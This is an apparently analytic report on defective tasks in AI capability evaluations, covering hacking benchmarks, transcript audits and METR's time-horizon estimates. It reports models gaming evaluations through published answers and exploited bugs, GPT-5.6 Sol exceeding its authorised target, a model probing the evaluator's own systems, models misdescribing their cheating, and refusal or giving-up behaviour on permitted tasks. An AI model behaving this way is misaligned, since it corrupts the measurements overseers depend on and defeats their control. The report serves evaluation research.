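Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* says a test should have a known solution, and suggests checking that a model can solve it. The second check is impossible for the tasks that matter most to an inability argument, which are those no current model can do. Human controls are also scarce. Irregular designs its "Expert" challenges to be difficult even for top security professionals, and METR has very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two of these, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, and the model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. People scored the results by hand, which makes a false rejection less likely than with an automatic checker, but there was no successful model attempt to use as a control.

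Evaluators can still use partial controls. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini in two scenarios on simulated networks, one belonging to an online retailer and a simpler one with two machines. It ran each scenario in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of the attack, and with part of the code needed to carry it out. No model solved either scenario without help or with the plan. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably.

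Those successes show that the last parts of the attack worked through the agent's own tools, and that the target data was there to steal. But the code may have bypassed a broken step. For example, if nothing in the retailer's network had revealed the server where the attack begins, a model that already had the server's address might still have succeeded. Because the models needed the code, OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations. That conclusion follows only if the parts of the attack that the code replaced also worked. They probably did, since all four models in the 2026 card passed scenarios with the same names, though OpenAI may have changed the scenarios by then.

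A plan leaves more of the work to the model than code does, so success with a plan would be stronger evidence. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further into the retailer's network, then got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server. Their progress confirms that the earlier steps work, but only the runs with solver code show that it is possible to get past that step.

A smaller hint can isolate one difficult step. In a later scenario, Binary Exploitation, the agent has to work out how a program on a server operates and then attack it. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses needed for the attack, which suggested that the rest of the task worked and that finding the addresses was the obstacle. GPT-5.3-Codex later succeeded without them, confirming that the task was hard and not broken.

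Cybench divides each challenge into subtasks, which are questions that lead the agent towards the flag. GPT-4o solved 17.5% of challenges with these questions and 12.5% without them. The hardest challenge it solved with the questions had taken the first human team 52 minutes, while the hardest it solved without them had taken 11 minutes. In the MOTP challenge, Zhang and colleagues ask which file contains the password and which programming operator is vulnerable. An agent can answer both by reading the source code, even if the server is down. Only the final question, which asks for the flag, requires a working server.

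Even partial solutions may not exist when the target is a real system. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which models try to break into phones, databases and other systems without planted vulnerabilities. Irregular doesn't know in advance how an attack could succeed, so it predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's defences and how closely experts have already examined it. It also places markers that reveal partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name that shouldn't be accessible through a web browser. If a model mentions the name while attacking through the browser, it has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the final goal.

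GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Some of the other 178 may have no solution that anyone could find with the permitted access, so Irregular judges capability across the whole suite rather than from any one failure. The benchmark also includes older software with known vulnerabilities. A successful attack on one of these would show that the connection, tools and checker worked, but not that the current version has a vulnerability to find.

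For an inability argument, failure against a real system has one advantage over failure on an artificial task: an attacker would face the same defences. Such a failure supports the claim that the model couldn't break into that system during the test, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill to break into others.

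## Reading transcripts to learn why an agent failed

When nobody has solved a task, the failed attempts may still show whether it is broken. In the sailing club example, agent B's transcript would show requests to a server that never replied, and agent C's would show the correct phrase followed by a rejection. Few real transcripts are that clear, and one round of testing can produce thousands of transcripts, so evaluators need a way to choose which ones to read and rules for interpreting them.

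### An audit of airline customer service

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the method on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants to change, cancel or get compensation for a flight. The agent must follow a written airline policy as it talks to the customer, looks up the booking in a database and makes any changes. The checker compares the agent's actions with an answer key.

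Kirgis and colleagues used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to look for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. A very low success rate can mean that a task is broken or just hard. Worse results from stronger agents are more suspicious, since those agents should have an advantage on a hard task that works. A plausible explanation in this benchmark is that a careful agent refuses a cancellation that the policy forbids, and then fails because the answer key requires the cancellation.

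These patterns helped them write a decision procedure, or rubric, for judging an attempt:

1. If the checker passed the attempt, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, treat the failure as genuine.
3. If the agent ignored the customer's main requests, treat the failure as genuine.
4. Otherwise, look for a fault in the task. The answer key might contradict the policy or the database, or accept only one reading of an ambiguous request.
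5. Blame the task only if such a fault is the best explanation for the failure.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric through Docent, citing evidence from the transcripts, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. The rubric errs toward treating tasks as sound, because any clear mistake by the agent ends the search for a defect in the task. An agent's mistakes can therefore hide a real defect, so it helps to read attempts by several models.

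The manual review found defects in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the instructions did not specify which reservation to cancel. The other eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

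### Why the average score doubled

The benchmark's usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent passes on every attempt. With five attempts per task, that share averaged 20.8% across the 13 models on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left after Kirgis and colleagues excluded the defective ones.

Excluding a different set of 25 tasks could not have raised the average much further. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 passes. If all of them had been on the remaining 25 tasks, the new score would have been 41.6%. The actual score was 40.0%, so agents reliably passed only 1.6% of the excluded tasks.

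We would expect that if the tasks were broken, but excluding the 25 hardest working tasks would have had a similar effect. The evidence that these tasks were broken comes from the manual review, and the new score only shows how much the excluded tasks affected the result.

The measure also exaggerates the effect of defects that cause only some attempts to fail. Suppose an ambiguous instruction lowers an agent's chance of passing from 100% to 60%. Its chance of passing five times in a row falls to 8%, but its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is still 99%. Hacking tests often count a task as solved after one success, so this ambiguity would barely affect their results, whereas a missing file that made every attempt fail would reduce both chances to zero.

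### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

Airline tasks don't test dangerous capabilities, but they are useful for studying task defects. Models have little reason to refuse them or underperform deliberately, so those causes of failure are less likely to be confused with defects in the task. Readers can also see that an answer key contradicts a written policy without being security experts, and researchers can publish the transcripts without helping attackers.

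The 50% defect rate does not transfer to CTFs, because 17 of the 25 defects involved the airline policy or the simulated customer, and CTFs have neither. The remaining eight resemble the missing files and wrong flags found in hacking benchmarks, but eight tasks from one benchmark can't establish a rate for another field.

More generally, models can keep failing for reasons that aren't visible in their scores. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) gives a possible example from hacking. It tested several agent designs on 30 web challenges, and the best ones each solved 19. Some of the remaining failures came from limits of the environment, such as having no tool to display web pages as a browser would. The paper also attributes the shared limit to weaknesses in how models reason about security, so not all of the failures are spurious.

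### How accurate the automatic readers were

Kirgis and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with their own and with those of a separate review by a team at Amazon, which they discovered after finishing their own review. In the table, precision is the share of tasks flagged by the model that the manual review also found defective, and recall is the share of defective tasks that the model flagged.

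| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Defects missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Since each judged about half the tasks to be defective, they would have agreed on about 25 by chance. The labels are therefore meaningful but not certain, and some of the answers counted as model errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

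The models' recall may also be slightly overstated. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a rubric on transcripts that nobody used to write it, but these figures cover all 50 tasks, including those that shaped the rubric. The researchers also had the models' initial verdicts before they did their manual check.

### What happens if an evaluator drops every flagged task

Suppose an evaluator trusts Sonnet 4.5 and drops all 33 tasks it flagged. The suite is much cleaner, since 16 of the 17 remaining tasks are sound, but the evaluator has also dropped nine sound tasks. Dropping the tasks GPT-5 flagged instead leaves 15, of which 13 are sound, and loses 12 sound tasks.

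The effect on the score depends on which sound tasks are removed. If they are typical, the average score on Sonnet 4.5's reduced set would be about 38%, close to the 40% on the manually cleaned set. If they are tasks that every model failed, the average would be about 59%. For GPT-5, the figures are 35% and 67%. The higher figures are probably more accurate than the lower ones, because the rubric is applied only to failed attempts and so tends to remove sound tasks that models find hard.

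For an inability argument, a score that is too high is a safer error than one that is too low, but it still weakens the argument. If a model fails all 25 tasks in a sound suite, its true success rate is below 11.3%, with 95% confidence. With only 16 sound tasks left, that bound rises to 17.1%. The hard tasks may also have been the best at distinguishing a dangerous model from a merely competent one.

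False alarms are a bigger problem in suites with fewer defects. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 36% of the sound airline tasks. At the same error rates, in a suite of 100 tasks with 10 broken, it would flag about 42 tasks, only about 10 of them correctly. GPT-5 would flag about 52, nine of them correctly.

The unflagged tasks would be much more informative, because Sonnet 4.5 would leave about 58 of the 100 unflagged and more than 99% of those would be sound. An evaluator could therefore accept the unflagged failures as genuine and have people examine the flagged ones instead of dropping them. This depends on recall staying high in the new field, which nobody can assume, because a subtle fault in a server may leave no sign in a transcript that a person or a model would recognise.

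### Failing before the tested skill is needed

Even when a task works correctly, an agent's failure can be weak evidence about the skill the task was meant to test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in long security tasks. It calls the point at which an agent first has what it needs to use the tested skill *exposure*, and classifies each attempt as a success, a failure before exposure, or a failure after exposure.

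Their main task tests whether an agent can remember a piece of information and use it later. The agent explores a small network, finds a randomly generated value, completes 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then has to use the value to reach the final result. The evaluator records ten checkpoints. The third, exposure, is reached only when the exact value appears in the agent's transcript. Shao and colleagues confirmed in advance that every task had a working solution.

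Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all 15 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 5. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the value it was supposed to remember. It passed five of the six attempts in which it did see the value, so its low score is not good evidence of a poor memory.

The transcripts suggested that Flash failed because it kept trying to log in through SSH, a protocol for remote access, when it should have been exploring the web services. To test this, Shao and colleagues ran the version with eight intermediate actions on 92 new random setups. In each setup, they ran the agent once with no extra message, once with a hint, and once with a placebo. The hint told the agent only which services used the web and which used SSH. The placebo had the same length and number of lines but no useful information. They later repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash without changing the task,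 the messages or the limits.

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, with the placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Finished the task, with the hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Finished the task, with the placebo | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after seeing the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

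For the older model, the hint removed most of the obstacle. Exposure results differed between the two conditions in 32 setups and were better with the hint in 29 of them, which would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0000026). An attacker could easily supply the same hint, so the 94% result with the hint is a better guide to the danger than the 64% without it.

These failures were genuine, since the tasks worked and a stronger model passed them. They are good evidence that Flash was bad at exploring the network by itself, but no evidence that it couldn't retain information. An argument that a model lacks a specific skill should therefore count only failures in runs where the model got far enough to need that skill, while an argument that it can't carry out a whole attack can count every failure.

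The newer model's results are harder to explain. The hint made the model less likely to find the value, and it usually failed even after finding it. Kirgis and colleagues treated a newer model doing worse than an older one as one sign that a task might be broken, but this task had a known solution. Shao and colleagues did not determine why the model failed after finding the value. The setup could still be responsible. For example, they limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which might suit one model better than another, but they didn't test this.

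Shao and colleagues also recorded their own technical faults separately from the agent's failures. In the Gemini 2.5 study, an error in the software that ran the experiment crashed seven of the 276 attempts. They left the affected pairs out of the main analysis, and the conclusion held whether they assumed that all or none of the crashed attempts would have reached exposure.

In another of their tasks, the researchers wanted to see what the agent would do if it got an ambiguous result, retried the action, and got a second ambiguous result. None of the 20 relevant attempts got that far, but most succeeded by another route. A high score can therefore also come from attempts that never used the skill the task was designed to test.

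### Refusals in the UK's hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* applies similar methods to its private hacking tests. The Institute ran nine models on 71 CTFs, with ten attempts at each, and collected 6,390 transcripts. It didn't name the models or their two developers. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

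The main problems were with the models' willingness to do the tasks. One model, labelled B4, refused outright in about 30% of its attempts. It usually submitted its refusal as though it were a flag, and when the scaffold marked this incorrect, it refused again. It used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it ran hardly any commands. The Institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

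Other models tried at first and then gave up. Three of them repeatedly wrote that the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more information, or told the user what to do. In the sample of unsolved tasks that the AI Security Institute scanned, 20% to 60% of these models' messages contained such statements. The Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn.

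None of this shows that the tasks were broken, and fixing them would not have stopped the refusals. The Institute did not rerun the tests after removing the refusals, so it is unknown how much the refusals affected the scores.

Some statements could be signs of either problem. One model gave up on a task, and its stated reason was that it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. The Institute treated this as resignation, but a model might well produce such a message either because it had overlooked the file or because the file really was missing. Someone has to look in the sandbox or run a known solution to find out which.

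The Institute's researchers read a sample of failed attempts, counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases, and had GPT-4.1 look for particular statements. GPT-4.1 was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read whole transcripts. Reading single messages works for refusals, which are visible in one message, but spotting a false rejection may require comparing the agent's answer with a file it opened much earlier. The Institute validated the scans only with spot checks.

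Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably be lower, because failed attempts tend to be the longest.

### Auditors that read the task files

Two systems from 2026 use language models to inspect the tasks themselves, with transcripts as optional extra evidence. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution, checker and environment. They tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review. BenchGuard found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them all. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instructions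 required drugs to be written in a chemical notation, but the checker looked for their ordinary names.

The team also tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently found 24 problems. The best single model identified 13 of them, and five models together found 20. The five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so people still had a lot to sort through. The whole audit cost less than $15.

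*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) worked on a much larger scale, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of them. It judges severity by considering whether most of five competent developers, given only the instructions, would produce a solution that the checker accepts. It should not flag a task that is hard but clear. The major problems also include checkers that accept wrong work, so the share of tasks broken in ways that underestimate capabilities is lower than 25.7%.

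The highest rate, 42.2%, was for benchmarks in the "Safety / Alignment" category. These mostly test things like harmful content and deception, so the rate is weak evidence about hacking tests. Four other benchmarks in the study, MLE-Dojo, MLR-Bench, MLRC-Bench and LLM Speedrunner, are closer to tests of AI research. The auditor reported major problems in 61 of their 428 tasks (14%). The rates for individual benchmarks ranged from 4.5% to 37.5%, but the highest comes from a benchmark with only eight tasks.

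Wang and colleagues ran this auditor both with and without transcripts of agents' attempts on eight benchmarks, and it reported major problems in more tasks when it had the transcripts. People who reviewed 25 of the major problems it reported with transcripts on SWE-bench Verified fully agreed with 92% of them. The auditor also found 14 of the 21 problems fixed in a set of repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's developers published independently, or 17 including partial matches.

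Without transcripts, the audit seems to miss many defective tasks. It reported major problems in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers had found 82 defective tasks, so it caught at most about a quarter of them. The engineers may have been too strict, but an evaluator should not treat a clean report from this kind of audit as proof that a task works.

Excluding every task with a major or minor flag raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly ten percentage points. Scores would also rise if the auditor simply flagged whatever agents failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it was not simply flagging failures. A stronger test would compare the increase with the effect of removing equally hard unflagged tasks.

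### Who checks the reader?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a language model reading transcripts is just another checker. It can misunderstand a task or apply a bad rubric, so someone has to check its verdicts, then someone has to check that check, and so on without end. It also costs money that an evaluator could spend on more tasks or more attempts.

They reply that they expect transcript analysis to provide useful evidence with reasonable effort, not to solve evaluation. Looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is more informative than running additional attempts, which is certainly true when the task is broken.

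On the airline tasks, the models found nearly all the defects that people found, but they also flagged between a third and a half of the sound tasks. Using two models helps only a little. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 29 of the same tasks, and six or seven of those were sound. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would both have wrongly flagged only about four. The difference is small, but it suggests that a second model will repeat some of the first one's errors.

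The reply is weakest for the tasks that matter most to an inability argument. In the airline tasks, the reader has the policy and the answer key, but in a difficult hacking task, the reader may have to decide whether an unfamiliar attack should have worked, which can require much of the skill the test is meant to measure. Written milestones make this easier if they are good. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which uses logs to automatically label agents' progress through CTFs, found that label quality depended directly on the milestones people had defined.

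The regress stops, however, if the reader's verdict leads to something people can test. If the model's verdict is that a server was down, an evaluator can try to connect to it. If the verdict is that the checker rejected a correct answer, someone can compare the answer with what the checker accepts. The verdict then only has to be good enough to show people where to look, and a false alarm wastes some of their time. The verdict becomes dangerous when an evaluator uses it to change a score, or to declare a failure genuine, without checking further.

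Evaluators can also measure a reader's accuracy without relying on anyone's opinion. They can take hacking tasks with working solutions, deliberately break some by removing a file or changing the expected flag, and have agents attempt both the broken and intact versions. The reader's recall is the share of planted defects it finds, and its false alarms are the defects it reports in the intact tasks. Planted defects may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so this test probably overstates recall, but it at least uses the kind of task on which the safety argument depends.

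## Defects that make models look more capable than they are

Most of the audits and repairs described so far started with tasks that models had failed, so they mainly found defects that lower scores. Other defects give an agent credit for work it didn't do. If those are common enough, a benchmark with many broken tasks could still overstate what a model can do, and an inability argument based on it would be stronger than it looks.

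### Passing without the skill

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the first agent passed, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The checker counted an unchanged booking database as success, so an agent that ignored the customer also passed.

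This is the benchmark in which Kirgis and colleagues later found 25 defective tasks, so it has serious errors in both directions. Which ones matter more depends on the agent. Suppose that a share *b* of the tasks is broken, a share *f* gives every agent a free pass, and an agent passes a share *p* of the rest. Its score is

s = f + (1 − b − f)p

The score is too high if *p* is below f/(b + f) and too low if *p* is above it. In a hypothetical suite with 10% broken tasks and 5% free passes, that value is one-third. An agent that passes 20% of the sound tasks would score 22%, and one that passes 80% would score 73%. The same suite can therefore overstate the capabilities of weak models and understate those of strong models, which are more likely to be near a risk threshold.

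Lenient checkers also affect tests of hacking. Zhu and colleagues report that applying their checklist to CVE-Bench reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the two main repairs. In nine tasks, the agent has to extract information from a website's database by measuring delays. The checker searched the database's log for a command used in such attacks, but the command could appear there even if it never ran. Requiring agents to produce data from a particular column lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. In three other tasks, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but agents could get credit by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by up to 10%. The team became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a task that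 should have been hard.

The larger figure, 32.5%, presumably refers only to the nine database tasks, which would make the effect on the full CVE-Bench score about 7 points at most. It can't be the drop on the whole benchmark, because nine of the 40 tasks are worth only 22.5 points. The same update fixed timing faults that had made results vary between runs, and some of those faults may have caused legitimate attempts to fail.

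### Published answers and other shortcuts

CTF flags are hard to guess. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess them in Cybench and never succeeded. But people have published solutions to many of the challenges, and CAISI recorded GPT-5 using them to pass three times and o3 once. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that at least 0.3% of all Cybench attempts succeeded by cheating. For CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the figure was at least 4.8%, mostly because several tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

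Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating. They gave 22 models web search and ran each once on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, without telling them not to cheat. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the transcripts. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%.

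The 78 passes were 15% of all attempts, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. The models were newer and had search tools, which explains some of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues also defined cheating more broadly, counting any search that named the challenge or its competition, even if the agent found nothing useful. Some of the 78 passes may therefore have been largely the agent's own work.

Broken tasks can lead models to cheat. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model was so persistent that it tried to reach the Institute's own evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a later test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its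 authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The Institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't rely on the models to report cheating, because when asked, they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. With METR's standard scaffold, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

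| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, half a year earlier, the same choice changed the estimate by only about an hour. The effect was so large for GPT-5.6 Sol partly because the model cheated on long tasks, and a time horizon of many hours depends on the results of relatively few long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative tasks.

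METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An estimate above 270 hours is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure, and it credits the model with work it didn't do. The 11.3-hour estimate looks more plausible but could be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

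METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, since Critical is a very high bar, but the scores OpenAI shared would be flawed too if the model also cheated on those benchmarks or if they contained broken tasks.

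### How counting cheating as failure can hide capability

An agent that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, in which case a zero for cheating is a spurious failure. Kouremetis and colleagues collected evidence on this by rerunning the same challenges with an instruction to solve them legitimately. The table shows how many of the 23 challenges some of the models passed. The averages exclude Grok 4.20, which mostly did nothing when given the new instruction.

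| Model | All passes, no instruction | Honest passes, no instruction | Honest passes, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Average of 21 models | 9.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

An evaluator who ran only the first version and counted cheating as failure would have scored Opus 4.8 at 35%. When told not to cheat, the model scored 87% without cheating. Differences of four challenges or fewer could be due to chance. The decline for Opus 4.6 is within that range, but the increases for the other three models are larger. Across the 21 models, honest passes rose by 44, about 60% of the 75 passes removed by the stricter scoring. Some of the new passes may involve cheating that the reviewers missed or solutions the models remembered from training.

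In a hacking test, cheating may itself demonstrate the skill being tested. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that cheating and competence in security are "expressions of the same underlying capability", because both can involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. This is true of an agent that breaks into the test's infrastructure, and scoring that attempt as zero would be badly misleading in a risk assessment. The argument applies less to an agent that copies a published answer, since a new target has no published answer to copy.

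Models that review runs for cheating also make mistakes. METR used a language model to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 27 of 385 runs, but people confirmed cheating in only 14. CAISI's reviewing models mistook legitimate CTF solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. An evaluator who automatically failed every flagged run would reject correct work.

A score that counts cheating as failure gives a lower estimate of a model's ability, so a developer can't use it alone to argue that the model is below a threshold. The developer could fix the loophole, state the rules and run the affected tasks again. If there is no time for that, it could check whether the model would still be below the threshold if every cheating attempt were counted as an honest success. This check would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is below a threshold, because counting its cheating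 attempts as successes gives a time horizon above 270 hours, and nobody knows what an estimate that high means.

### Reviewing only the failures

Correcting only the failed runs can only raise a score, and METR calls its own review of failed runs "a highly biased procedure". Checking only the passing runs for cheating biases the score downward, which is more dangerous when arguing that a model lacks a capability, because it can make the model look less capable than it is.

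Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at different tasks, with 40 recorded passes and 60 recorded failures. A reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen failures and finds that three were spurious. At that rate, nine of the 60 failures were spurious, and the corrected score is 49%.

The reviewer then reads 20 of the passes and finds that four were false. At that rate, eight of the 40 passes were false, so the score falls back to

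40 + 9 − 8 = 41%

The reviewer has to scale each error rate to the size of its group. Adding three passes and subtracting four would give 39%, which moves the score in the wrong direction. Samples this small also leave a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so they can show that both kinds of error exist but can't establish the correct score. Reading all 100 transcripts would remove the sampling error, but not the reviewer's own mistakes.

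Nadgir and colleagues checked CORE-Bench for defects that could raise scores and defects that could lower them, and found more tasks with shortcuts than with errors. A shortcut inflates the score only when an agent takes it, so these counts don't show which problem affected scores more.

### Benchmarks and messy real work

METR has a broader reason to worry less about underestimates, which is that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In early 2025, when models had time horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity, even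 on short tasks.

According to one of the main researchers on METR's time horizon work, AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to create more realistic training environments than the companies do.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the gap between checkable tasks and other work still exists.

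But AI now seems to have a large effect on real research. METR also studied AI development at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Still, the productivity results from early 2025 are no longer a good guide to how far real work trails benchmarks.

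The strength of the upper-bound argument also depends on the threat. METR used it for two dangers that require AI to work reliably with little help: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and surviving independently while evading law enforcement. It did not assess misuse. A criminal using a model to break into computers can spend more time than the test allowed, install better tools, choose an easier target and step in when the agent gets stuck. More computing power may not add much by itself, since METR saw only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. Human help could matter more, as the short hint to Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

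Evaluators also can't subtract the error that overstates a model's capabilities from the one that understates them, because nobody has measured the gap between benchmarks and real work precisely enough. The gap is a good reason to expect that one or two broken tasks won't hide an AI system that can automate a laboratory, but it doesn't justify ignoring a dead server in a hacking test.

### Which way different suites err

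A missing file or dead server lowers scores, unless an agent cheats to get around the problem. A checker that looks for a side effect of success, such as a log entry, tends to raise scores. Unit tests can raise or lower scores, since they may be too lenient or too strict. The table gives the probable net effect for suites where there is enough evidence to judge.

| Suite | What raises scores | What lowers scores | Probable net error |
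|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Tests that skip some kinds of input | None measured | Too high, by about 31 points in one set of kernels |
| CVE-Bench before version 2.0 | Lenient checks on 12 tasks | Timing faults, effect not measured | Too high |
| Cybench with internet access | Published answers | Cheating counted as failure | Too high or too low, depending on the scoring |
| NYU CTF Bench | Not measured | 10% to 13% of challenges faulty | Probably too low without internet access |
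| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Not measured | 13 of 46 tasks broken | Too low, by up to 28 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Shortcuts in 20 of 45 tasks | Errors in 15 of 45 tasks | Too low for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code |
| τ-Bench Airline | Free passes on 38% of tasks | Up to half the tasks defective | Too high for weak agents, too low for strong ones |

Zhu and colleagues report that broken tasks in OSWorld lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Since 28% of the tasks were broken, that figure would be exact only if the agent could have passed all 13 broken tasks.

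It is harder to tell whether SWE-bench Verified overstates or understates what models can do. Its unfair tests lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers, but memorised fixes and incomplete tests raise scores, and no study has measured all three effects on the same model. Whether METR's time horizon suite overstates or understates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how much of the model's cheating was on tasks it could have completed without cheating. The direction of the error is least certain for the private hacking suites that governments and AI companies use. The AI Security Institute checks its results for cheating, but neither it nor the companies seem to have published a review of equal samples of passes and failures.

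## What risk reports concluded after finding broken tasks

An evaluator who finds broken tasks during a risk assessment has to decide whether they change the conclusion. METR had to make this decision in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it published enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

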